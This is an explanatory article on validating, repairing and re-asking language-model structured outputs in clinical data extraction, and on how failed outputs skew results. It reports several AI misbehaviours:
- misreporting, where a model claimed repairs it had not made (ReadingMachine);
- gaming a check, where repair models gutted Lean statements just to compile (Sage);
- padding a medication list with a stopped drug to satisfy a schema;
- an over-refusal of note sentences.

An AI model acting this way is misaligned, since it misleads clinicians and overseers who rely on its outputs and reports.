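Rogic and colleagues say that these two models tended to summarise. That can't explain most of the difference, because a summary would also fail the normalised check. The normalised rates were above 98%, so nearly all the quotes that failed only the strict check must have had the right letters and digits in the right order, with different punctuation. The normalised check's tolerance is useful for mouse strains, because authors write C57BL/6 as "C57/Bl6" and other variants, but it is dangerous for drug doses, as the table shows.

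The answers were much less reliable than the quotes. Across all experiments, GPT-4o identified the mouse strains correctly in 77% of cases and the cell lines in 59%. In one case it reported the strain FVB/NJ when the record mentioned only FVB. The quotes in such cases were faithful and contained the correct name, so a person could spot the mistake at once by comparing the quote with the answer. In another case, GPT-4o mistook "NoCa", a label for patients with no cancer, for a cell line.

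#### When models can't copy, or have nothing to copy

Small models can copy text inaccurately even when the output format is enforced. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) used a local 7-billion-parameter model to turn interviews into education plans that quoted the parents. Under an enforced schema, only 25% of the quotes were verbatim. After further training on 582 examples, the same model with the same decoder reached 81%. The test used only ten interviews, all synthetic.

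Windisch and colleagues suggest having the model return the position of the evidence in the text instead of quoting it. Ordinary code could then copy the passage exactly, though the model could still choose the wrong passage.

Sometimes the source has no suitable passage. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches hospital discharge summaries for text to justify the diagnosis codes assigned to each stay. The pipeline found no supporting passage for 20.6% of the codes. It may have missed some passages, but a schema that requires a quote for every code would encourage the model to add filler, as a minimum list length does.

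### A label with and without a quote

Windisch and colleagues tested whether requiring a quote changes the answer itself. They gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial had admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body), both or neither. Models could also answer "unclear". They returned only the label in one condition, and the label followed by a quote on the next line in the other, a layout that avoids JSON and its escaping rules.

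The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. Each model labelled every trial three times in each condition. Coverage here means the share of runs whose label was neither invalid nor "unclear".

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Coverage, label and quote | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
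| Invalid, label only | 0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Invalid, label and quote | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quote | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Runs with a quote that passed the verbatim check | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predictions judged to have support | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

Asking for a quote lowered coverage for all three models. GPT-5.2 and Claude answered "unclear" slightly more often, while most of Gemini's loss came from invalid outputs. Accuracy, based on the majority of the three runs, also fell for all three, but only Claude's six-point drop was statistically significant. Among the trials the models labeled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored slightly better with the quote, and Claude scored worse. So asking for evidence doesn't reliably make a model more accurate. The output format may have limited the benefit by putting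 the label before the quote.

The models gave valid quotes in 83.3–91.2% of all runs, but this range understates how accurately they copied because it includes runs in which the model answered "unclear" and didn't need to give a quote. Of the quotes the models gave, about 99% of GPT-5.2's, 97% of Gemini's and 97% of Claude's passed. GPT-5.2 has the lowest figure in the table because it abstained most often.

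#### Whether the quote supports the label

Windisch and colleagues then gave each label and its quote, without the abstract, to all three models and asked whether the quote supported the label. Unlike a verbatim check, this tests whether the quote alone establishes the claim. The models found support for between 48.0% and 78.8% of the predictions, depending on which model made the prediction and which one judged it. Models also rejected many of their own quotes, with Gemini accepting only 59.0% of its own.

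Some of this shortfall is due to the task. The label "localised" means that a trial admitted patients with localised disease but not those with metastatic disease, and one sentence rarely establishes both facts. The label "both" may need two sentences from different parts of the abstract, but the check accepted only a single unbroken passage. Nobody compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts, and Windisch and colleagues treat the judges' verdicts as an approximate signal.

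Checking whether a judge considered a prediction supported separated right labels from wrong ones much better than checking for a verbatim quote. The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. Keeping only predictions with a verbatim quote hardly changed the scores. Claude's, for example, went from 0.777 to 0.774. Keeping only predictions that a judge considered supported raised Claude's score to between 0.856 and 0.917.

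Not every model gained from the filter. Gemini scored 0.945 before filtering and between 0.932 and 0.951 afterwards, although the judges rejected 41–52% of its predictions. A hospital that used this filter on Gemini would have staff review about half the trials by hand for almost no improvement in the rest.

### Fourteen models and their clinical claims

A September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on a harder task. The models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes in two or three sentences, using sections from four American clinical guidelines. After each claim, they had to name the guideline section and copy a short passage from it. GPT-4o mini had written the questions from those same guidelines, so the guidelines were known to contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues call this a favourable setting for the models.

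They followed every claim through three stages. First, software looked for a quote attached to the claim. Then it applied the verbatim check. Finally, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the claim and its quotes and decided whether they supported every point, some points or none, or contradicted the claim. These are the results for half of the fourteen models:

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Claims with full support | Full support after a search for better quotes |
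|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The two lowest-ranked models failed mainly at the first two stages. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer, where the software couldn't match them to individual claims, and nearly a third of Haiku's quotes failed the verbatim check. The other five models almost always supplied a real passage, but differed in how much of the claim it covered.

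Claude Opus 5 rarely attached an irrelevant quote. Of its 645 claims with a verbatim quote, 399 were only partly supported by the quote and two were not supported at all. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but the twelfth week was not in it. Most of the shortfalls were added details like this. In 40 cases the claim was stronger than the quote, for example when something a doctor may consider became something a doctor should do.

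Long sentences are harder to support fully because they contain more points. Claude Opus 5 wrote many more sentences of at least 35 words than GPT-5.4 did, and its quotes fully supported only 28.1% of them. But even for sentences of fewer than 25 words, its quotes fully supported 59.3%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4, so length explains only part of the gap.

#### Better quotes for the same claims

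The missing evidence was usually in the guidelines. For each claim with an unsupported addition, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections that the answering model had read. It found suitable passages for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 such claims, which raised the share of claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. Software checked that the passages were verbatim, but only DeepSeek judged whether they supported the claims, so the 85.1% figure is less certain than the 37.1% figure.

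The prompt partly caused the weak quotes, since it asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, quotes were about 27% longer. The share of claims fully supported by their quotes rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4, while the share with a verbatim quote barely changed for either model. GPT-4.1 mini did worse with the new wording because it attached fewer quotes. For the stronger models, though, a prompt that asks for the "shortest" substring probably makes the answer harder for a person to check.

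#### How far to trust the judge

All these support figures come from verdicts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the fourteen models under test. To check it, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs, and with each other on 91.4%. Both accepted all 30 claims the model had marked as fully supported. They also judged a few claims fully supported that it had rated lower, so the model was, if anything, slightly too strict.

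Zhang and colleagues repeated the judging with two other models. Among claims with a verbatim quote, DeepSeek, the original judge, had found full support for 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5 mini gave nearly the same figures, and the stricter Grok 4.3 gave 29.6% and 64.1%. The share of fully supported claims therefore depends on the judge, but GPT-5.4 scored well above Claude Opus 5 with all three. The results also vary by chance, because when the researchers generated all the answers two more times, Claude Opus 5 had full support for about 43% of its claims each time, compared with 37.1% the first time.

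In *EviDx* (2026), a model marked evidence for diagnoses in medical cases under an exact-substring rule. Physicians judged these passages far more favourably, rating 507 of 515 (98.4%) as both relevant and useful. But relevance is a weaker standard than support. The sentence about stopping atorvastatin is highly relevant to whether a patient takes a statin, but it shows that the patient doesn't.

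### What a passed check proves

Passing a verbatim check proves that a quotation's exact text occurs in a document or, if the check is looser, that similar text does. The check exposes most invented passages, but much of the padding in fixed-length lists is real text and passes too.

The sentence about stopping atorvastatin passes every variant of the check. A support check should catch the false entry easily, but only if the judge receives the whole claim. The JSON entry contains only a drug name and a quote, and the claim that the patient takes the drug now is in the list's name, `current_medications`. A judge that sees only "atorvastatin" and the sentence could reasonably accept the entry because the sentence mentions atorvastatin. The developer therefore has to write out the full claim: "The patient currently takes atorvastatin."

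The length of the quote also matters. If the prompt had asked for the shortest possible evidence, the model could have copied only the word "atorvastatin". That quote would pass the verbatim check, but neither a judge nor a doctor who looked only at the table could tell that the patient had stopped taking the drug.

A quote can also support a wrong claim. Suppose another patient's note says "Takes lisinopril 10 mg every morning" near the top and "Switch lisinopril to amlodipine today" at the end. The first sentence, read alone, establishes that the patient takes lisinopril, but the second shows that this is about to change. Similarly, seven of the cancer trials seemed to have admitted only metastatic patients because their abstracts mentioned no others, and the human annotator who relied on the abstracts got them wrong too. The full papers showed that patients with localised disease had also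 been eligible.

None of these checks can find a drug that the model left out, because a missing entry has no quote to check.

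## Parsing, validating and asking again

Software must parse a reply before it can check the quotes in it. If the reply doesn't parse or breaks the schema, a pipeline can discard it, repair it or ask the model again, and many pipelines try several of these in turn. The more elaborate steps recover more replies, but they can also change more of what the model wrote.

### Repairs by ordinary code

Pipelines usually start with a strict parser, which wastes data by rejecting a correct answer over a single backtick. Some researchers accept that waste. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* (2026), four models extracted facts from 9,978 immunology abstracts. The software retried a failed call up to three times, then recorded an extraction failure. Those abstracts contributed no data, but the records show how many were lost.

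Removing a code fence is the safest repair, because the fence isn't part of the answer. When Luo and colleagues tested 21 sample records, this repair alone brought Phi-4 to 100% valid JSON. The validator still has to check the contents afterwards, since a fence can hide other faults.

If there is text around the JSON, the software can look for the first opening bracket and keep everything up to its partner. The discarded text is usually a pleasantry, but it can be a warning, as in this invented reply:

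```text
The note names only two current medications. To reach three,
I added atorvastatin, which the patient stopped in March.
{"current_medications": [ ... ]}
```

The extraction step discards the model's disclosure of the padding. Keeping only the first object also means that the software stores the uncorrected version if a model writes an object and then corrects it, and loses every drug after the first when a model writes a separate object for each drug. It is safer to count the objects and reject any reply that has more than one.

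A looser method ignores the structure and searches for an expected word. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, had Mistral 7B label sentences from psychiatric notes as negative, neutral or positive. Fewer than 1% of the sentences came back without a usable label. Some of these replies had an explanation after the label in the same string, so the researchers' code searched for one of the three words. That works unless the explanation contains another of the three, as in "neutral, nothing negative here".

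Syntax repair adds the commas, brackets and quotation marks that the model left out. Putting quotation marks around `300mg` keeps every character. But if a developer bypasses the strict parser by running the reply as program code, an unquoted blood pressure of `128/68` could become 1.88, because the slash means division.

### Field checks that change or drop values

Some validators change values while checking them. Pydantic's default mode, which Verma used in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, converts types where it can, so the text "42" passes as the number 42. This is harmless for a dose, but a hospital number such as "00417" could lose its leading zeros if the schema wrongly declares that field as a number.

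Pipelines also have to deal with one bad item in an otherwise good reply. Zhou and Miller (2024), in *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models*, asked models to divide 50 discharge summaries into sections such as "Allergies" and "Hospital course". For each section, the model had to choose a name from a fixed list and copy the section's opening and closing words. The software repeated the request until the reply had the right layout. It then deleted every section whose name wasn't on the list or whose opening words weren't in the note.

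Deleting a section can affect its neighbours. The software ends each section where the next one starts, unless it finds the copied end words earlier. If the model miscopies the opening of "Allergies", the software deletes that section. Its text then belongs to no section, or to the previous section if that section's end words are wrong too.

To keep more sections, Zhou and Miller also tried ignoring capitals in the names and accepting copied words that scored at least 90 out of 100 for similarity to a passage in the note. These are the F1 scores:

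| Model | Both tolerances | Copied words must match exactly | Names must match exactly too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

These models are all old, but the table still shows how repair can hide a difference between models. GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2 tie at 0.64, but tolerant matching accounts for about two fifths of Tulu 2's score and almost none of GPT-3.5's.

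In *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) relied on code to clean up model output at a community health centre in Beijing. ZuoyiGPT, a Chinese medical model, listed each patient's symptoms, drugs and dietary advice in groups of three, for example a drug, the word "dosage" and an amount. The code turned these groups into a table, merged different names for the same thing, such as "oil" and "cooking oil", and deleted entries that read "not mentioned". After that deletion, an item the model had marked "not mentioned" looks the same as one it skipped.

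Among 3,898 entries in 200 expert-annotated records, the researchers counted 430 errors, including 119 formatting errors in drug doses. ZuoyiGPT sometimes repeated the drug's name where the dose should have been. Clean-up code can't recover such a dose because the reply doesn't contain it.

### Retries and re-asks

A pipeline can send the same request again (a plain retry) or re-ask with the validation error.

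Retrying can fix occasional failures. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini turn 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis into spreadsheet rows. The model produced no output for two reports, and sending them again solved the problem. A prompt that stressed the required structure worked less well. It reduced column-order errors from 30 to 21, but omitted columns rose from 18 to 21 and wrong column names from 113 to 147. Switching to the model providers' structured-output functions removed all three kinds of error.

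Retrying until an output is valid also selects among the model's answers. Suppose the schema requires three drugs, and for the clinic note a model returns the honest list of two 80% of the time and a padded list of three 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent and the pipeline allows five, it ends up with a padded list with probability

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

The validator rejects every list that is accurate but shorter than the required length. Asking the model again can be even worse, because the error message includes an instruction to lengthen the list, as Barali and Paudel's tests showed.

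Re-asks depend on good error messages. In Verma's data, 354 of 1,101 retry messages (32.2%) reported only a parse error, although the JSON inside the code fence also broke the schema. A model that removed the fence would fail again on a fault missing from the message. Verma suggests removing the fence first and validating what is inside, but didn't test whether this makes re-asks more successful. Failed attempts also cost money. On the Wikipedia questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 3.04 calls on average for the three-step task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96.

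Asking a model again can remove evidence that a sentence was hard to classify. When Mistral returned two labels for a sentence, such as "neutral-negative", Valentine and colleagues ran the sentence again with a prompt that emphasised returning only one. The new label fits the table, but the table no longer shows that the model first gave two.

A model's account of a repair isn't reliable either. In *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system that organises findings from many documents into themes, a model sometimes returned faulty themes unchanged and reported that it had repaired them. Software therefore has to validate every new reply in full.

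### A repair loop for clinical codes

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested re-asks on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 320 clinical scenarios from ten specialties, which Shen had based on guidelines and textbooks. The schema covered diagnosis codes, procedure codes, dose units, how often to give a drug, a confidence score and two safety flags. The prompt stated the schema's rules and included two example outputs.

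The loop works like this:

1. The model writes an output.
2. A validator checks that each required field is present and has the right type, an allowed value, the right pattern and a number within range.
3. If there are errors, the software sends the model the scenario, its output, the list of errors and the schema, and asks for a correction that preserves clinical accuracy.
4. The new output goes back to the validator. After three unsuccessful repairs, the software records a failure.

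| Model | Valid at first | Valid after one repair | Valid after two repairs | Never valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.4% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 3 |
| All 960 outputs | 89.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 10 |

The third repair rescued nothing. The loop was cheap, at 1.11 to 1.20 calls per scenario on average.

In 102 of the 106 invalid outputs (96%), the first fault was a value outside the allowed set or in the wrong pattern, which Shen describes as a matter of notation. Typical cases were `BD` where the schema required `BID` (both mean twice daily), `qd` for `QD`, and `CPT_74140` for the procedure code `74140`. Ordinary code could correct all three from a lookup table, without the risk of a model changing another field. Shen lists combining rules with model repairs as future work.

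The 99.0% figure measures only format, and Shen did not measure clinical correctness before or after the repairs. The validator checked the pattern of each code but not whether the code exists, so an invented procedure code with five digits would pass. Shen also reports that no scenario went from valid to invalid, but the loop couldn't have produced such a case because it stops at the first valid output. A repair that corrected the frequency but changed the diagnosis to another well-formed code would count as a success.

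The starting rates are also specific to this configuration. In Shen's test, Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output on the first attempt 85.9% of the time. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (2026), the same model made JSON errors in 96.0% of counting tasks and 99.6% of filtering tasks on real hospital records when it had to answer directly, and the researchers dropped it from the rest of their analysis.

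#### When the schema is wrong

Two features of Shen's schema deserve a closer look, because in both cases a truthful output could fail.

The safety flags recorded whether someone had checked the patient's allergies and screened for drug interactions, but the schema allowed only `true`. Nothing in the loop performed either check, so `false` would have been accurate, but the validator would have reported an error. An output could pass only by recording that the checks had been done. Because `false` is outside the allowed set, it would fall among the 96% of failures that Shen attributes to notation. Shen doesn't report how many of those failures were `false` flags.

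The schema's other problem was that it allowed only five dose units: mg, ml, g, mcg and units. Shen gives mg/kg/hour as a typical value that still failed after the last repair. It is a normal unit for continuous infusions dosed by the patient's weight. A model could have passed validation by shortening it to mg. For a 70 kg patient, 0.5 mg/kg/hour is 35 mg every hour, which is 70 times the shortened dose of 0.5 mg.

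The list of frequencies has a similar gap. It ranges from every four hours to once a day, plus "as needed", so it has no weekly option and the nearest regular frequency is once a day. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them.

A loop that rewards validity can reward false statements when the schema excludes the true one. Shen does not draw this conclusion, which is an inference from the schema's design and not a result of the study. Some of the ten failures may have been accurate, and the repair may have made some of the 96 repaired outputs false.

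*Sage* (2026) provides evidence of this pattern in another field, the translation of mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a computer can check. When the only test is whether the statement compiles, the model repairing it often deletes the statement's hypotheses or makes them trivial, so the result compiles but no longer has its original meaning. Sage's repair loop ends only when the statement also passes a check of its meaning.

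Better rules would solve most of the clinical schema's problems. The program that screens for interactions should set the flag itself, and a unit field needs an "other" option that sends the record to a person.

### A second model that reformats

Some pipelines give the malformed reply to another model and ask it to change only the format. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues recommend this for their formatting errors. In their example, ZuoyiGPT lists amlodipine with a frequency of once a day and a dose of 10 mg, and Kimi, a general-purpose model, rewrites this as "10 mg/day". The two are equivalent here, but rewriting 5 mg twice daily as "10 mg/day" would lose the schedule.

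Kimi receives only ZuoyiGPT's output and the formatting rules, so it can't look up a missing dose and might invent one. When the researchers used Kimi to extract data directly from the records, it occasionally added drugs or foods that weren't in the text.

How much the second model may change depends on its prompt. The prompt in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) lets the model skip an item that "seems like gibberish", and many clinical abbreviations fit that description. In *StageWell* (2026), which deals with counselling dialogues, the model must return the smallest valid object when it can't recover the original meaning. If a medication list has no minimum length, the smallest valid object contains an empty list, and a reader would conclude that the patient takes no medication.

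*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a much safer prompt, which tells the model to preserve the content character for character except for changes that JSON requires, such as escaping a quotation mark. Software can often check compliance by searching the original reply for each repaired value.

#### Wrong keys and empty lists

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, needed a rescue stage before they could score their results. Five models extracted details such as sample sizes, variables and effect sizes from 52 papers in five fields, one of them medical. A model either read all the papers in a field at once or read them one at a time and then combined the results. It had to return a list with at least one entry under a particular key. Code re-parsed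 the malformed replies, and a language model helped with the rescue. The table shows the share of malformed outputs before any of this:

| Model | All papers at once | One paper at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.9% | 65.4% |

Almost all the failures were wrong keys or empty lists. Software can easily repair a wrong key by renaming `result` to `answers`, provided the reply contains only one list. An empty list has nothing to repair, so filling it requires a new extraction. It is also correct if the paper has no such item, but Tan and colleagues count every empty list as a failure.

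This difference may help explain an odd result for Qwen 3.5 9B. The model broke the format almost four times as often when it read one paper at a time (255 failures) as when it read all the papers at once (66 failures). Yet after the rescue, its F1 score on the harder method questions, most of which link several fields, was 42.6% with single papers and 20.3% with all the papers at once. Of the single-paper failures, 240 were wrong keys, so the answers were probably still there, while the 66 failures with all the papers were all empty lists. The shorter input probably also made the task easier. All the study's main scores come from rescued outputs, so a team that ran this model without a rescue stage should expect lower scores.

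### Human review

People who correct these outputs also make errors. Nachbar and colleagues found that about 7.5% of the case report data that staff had entered during routine work was incorrect. Poser and colleagues compared 540 values with a reference that a group of doctors had agreed on. Trained medical staff made 79 errors and neurologists made 22. The neurologists could see the staff's and models' answers as well as the reports. This suggests that reviewers do better when they have other answers to compare, but it also means that the neurologists' answers weren't independent.

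Reviewers can't read everything, so the pipeline has to select what to show them. Poser and colleagues combined the answers of three models and accepted a value if at least two agreed. For three of the 540 values, no two models agreed, and the researchers excluded these from the analysis rather than counting them as errors. In a working registry, a person should review such values first.

### Which errors software may repair alone

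Software can safely repair a reply if only one correction is possible and that correction changes no clinical value. *PEARL* (2026), which extracts the reasoning in scientific papers, has a similar rule. Its code fixes structural faults and logs every change, but records a failure if a fix would need an inference that the evidence doesn't support. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) restricts a model's repairs to a list of permitted edits, then rechecks protected content and keeps unresolved cases, with their error reports, for a person to review.

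Applied to the faults above, the rule gives this division:

| Software may repair | A person should decide |
|---|---|
| A code fence around one object | Several objects that disagree, or surrounding text with a warning about the content |
| A wrong key when only one field is missing | A value that could belong to either of two fields |
| Notation with an exact equivalent, such as BD for BID | A value with no equivalent in the schema, such as mg/kg/hour |
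| Missing quotation marks around `300mg` | A missing dose |
| A quote that differs from the note only in its line breaks | A quote with a different number or word |
| | A list that is empty or shorter than the schema requires |
| | Two labels where the schema allows one |
| | A safety flag that says nobody did the check |

The pipeline can handle a truncated reply separately, by running the request again with a higher length limit. It should always keep the raw reply alongside any repaired version so that a reviewer can see what changed. If the same accurate value keeps failing validation, a person should correct the schema rather than the value.

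## What failed outputs do to clinical and research results

Some outputs stay invalid after every repair and retry, and the analyst has to decide what to do with them. The usual choices are to exclude them, count them as wrong, or record a default such as "absent".

Excluding failed outputs measures how good the model's answers are when software can read them. Counting failed outputs as wrong measures how often the whole pipeline delivers a correct answer, but this requires a reference answer for every case, so it is only possible in a test. Recording a default value for each failed output gives the figures an analyst would get from a table in which nobody had marked the failures.

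### A thousand notes

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 notes, one per patient, and 200 of the patients have a certain condition. The output fails to parse for 30 of those 200 and for 20 of the other 800. Every output that parses is correct.

| | Marked "present" | Marked "absent" | Output failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 170 | 0 | 30 | 200 |
| Doesn't have it | 0 | 780 | 20 | 800 |

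The true prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, is 20%. Sensitivity is the medical name for recall, here the share of patients with the condition whom the pipeline marks as having it. The same outputs give these results:

| Treatment of failures | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 170/950 = 17.9% | 170/170 = 100% | 950/950 = 100% |
| Count as wrong | No estimate | 170/200 = 85% | 950/1,000 = 95% |
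| Record "absent" | 170/1,000 = 17.0% | 170/200 = 85% | 970/1,000 = 97% |

Excluding failed outputs makes the pipeline look perfect, even though it has lost 15% of the patients who have the condition. Recording failures as "absent" by default gives a higher accuracy than counting them as wrong, because 20 of the failed outputs belong to patients without the condition, for whom "absent" is correct. With this default, a pipeline that failed on every note would still be 80% accurate.

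An analyst who doesn't know which of the 50 patients with failed outputs have the condition can still calculate bounds on its prevalence. The prevalence is 17.0% (170/1,000) if none of them has it and 22.0% (220/1,000) if all of them do. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of outputs that failed, here 5%. The bounds hold only if the parsed outputs are right, so wrong values would add uncertainty.

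### When failures depend on the patient

Exclusion would have given the right prevalence if the outputs had failed equally often in both groups. With a failure rate of 5% in each, the pipeline would have lost 10 patients with the condition and 40 without it, leaving 190 with the condition out of 950, or 20%. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. The default would still have given too low a prevalence, at 19.0%.

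"Missing at random" is a weaker assumption than its name suggests. It allows failures to depend on things the analyst can observe, such as the length of a note. But among notes alike in those respects, failures must not depend on whether the patient has the condition.

The thousand notes could meet this condition. Suppose 250 of them are long, and 150 of those belong to patients with the condition. One in five long notes fails, whatever the patient has, which gives the 30 and 20 failures above. None of the 750 short notes fails, and 50 of them belong to patients with the condition. Among the long notes that parsed, 120 of 200 patients (60%) have the condition, compared with 50 of 750 (6.7%) among the short ones. Weighting each figure by its share of all notes gives

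0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 6.7% = 20%,

which is the true prevalence.

This correction doesn't work if the condition makes failure more likely among notes of the same length, for example because its notes are full of laboratory values that break the JSON. You can't tell from the parsed outputs whether this is happening, so someone has to read the failed notes, of which there are 50 in this example.

In practice, failures often depend on what the note contains. In the hospital notes that Neveditsin and colleagues used, failures rose slightly with note length and differed by note type. In Valentine and colleagues' psychiatric notes, Mistral 7B left some sentences unlabelled because it refused to process them, in one case because the sentence mentioned a patient's sexual assault. The researchers ran the refused sentences again, but a pipeline that dropped them would lose information about a particular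 group of patients.

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institutes of Health, provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked 46 older models whether each of 380 notes documented each of 29 conditions. GPT-4 had 94 missing answers, 87 of them from three notes that were too long for it. Longer notes also tended to list more conditions. Discharge notes had a median of 1,553 words and an average of 5.1 conditions, compared with 1,043 words and 3.6 conditions for admission notes.

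Qwen 1 14B, an early open-weight model, gave no usable answer to 65.0% of the questions. The notes documented 1,666 conditions, but the width of the confidence interval around the model's recall suggests that recall was calculated from only about 400 of them. If so, about 76% of the questions with the answer "yes" had no usable reply, compared with about 63% of those with the answer "no", so the missing answers were probably not a random sample.

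### How much the choice changes published scores

The effect is small when few outputs fail. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules and excluded replies that didn't parse. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%. Sonnet's two replies that didn't parse each contained two JSON objects, the second correcting the first.

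Mukherjee and colleagues also dropped missing answers and then recalculated their scores with each one counted as a mistake. For 42 of the 46 models, the F1 score fell by a median of 0.6 points. The other four, which had far more missing answers, fell much further:

| Model | Missing answers | F1, missing answers dropped | F1, missing answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1 14B | 65.0% | 58.7% | 5.4% |
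| Llama 2 13B | 31.0% | 45.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.8% | 54.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7% | 28.4% | 18.4% |

Counting missing answers as wrong is particularly harsh here because the right answer to most questions was "no". Each missing reply to one of those questions became a false positive, as if the model had reported a condition the patient didn't have. Based on the same estimate of 400, defaulting to "no" would have given Qwen 1 14B an F1 score of roughly 21%. The model's score is therefore 59%, 21% or 5%, depending on which of the three ways of treating missing answers is used.

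#### The risk-of-bias benchmark

A September 2026 benchmark can be used to check how exclusion affects a comparison of newer models. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on risk-of-bias assessment, which judges whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. In each of 626 assessments, a model had to answer 22 detailed questions, rate five areas of the trial and give an overall rating. The end-to-end score is the share of assessments in which every step followed from the one before under the official rules. It measures consistency, so a model can score well and still misjudge the trial.

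The software retried any reply with invalid JSON or an answer code that wasn't allowed. Huang and colleagues scored only the outputs that eventually parsed, and they list how many each model had. Here are five of the ten, with a last column that counts every lost output as inconsistent:

| Model | Parsed, out of 626 | Published end-to-end score | Score over all 626 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 554 | 45.1% | 39.9% |
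| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 38.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 618 | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 626 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Baichuan M3 | 570 | 11.6% | 10.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first either way, but its lead over Gemini 3 Flash shrinks from 6.7 points to 1.6. If all 72 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lost outputs had been consistent, it would have scored 51.4%. Its published score of 45.1% therefore falls within a possible range of more than 11 points, compared with less than a quarter of a point for Gemini 3 Flash.

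#### Averages and rare cases

A robustness check based on average scores can also miss a local problem. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compared skipping failed outputs with replacing them by random answers. The scores changed by less than half a point for all 15 models, but they were averages over several datasets and prompt settings. In one run on Chinese data, an 8-billion-parameter medical model failed on 24.5% of cases, so the average would be of little use to a hospital using that configuration.

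Excluding failed outputs can also distort results for rare but serious cases. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had six models sort 300 patient messages by urgency. They excluded parse failures from all scores, including the safety measures. No model had more than eight parse failures (2.7% of messages), but only 26 messages were emergencies. If all eight failures had been among them, emergency recall would have been calculated without 31% of the emergencies.

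Some researchers drop a whole model when too many of its outputs fail. Epstein left out Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty and the questions it did answer would have been a biased subset. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* also excluded Llama 3.1 8B. This avoids a misleading score, but leaving the least reliable models out of the results table makes the tested models look more dependable as a group than they were.

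### Defaults that look like findings

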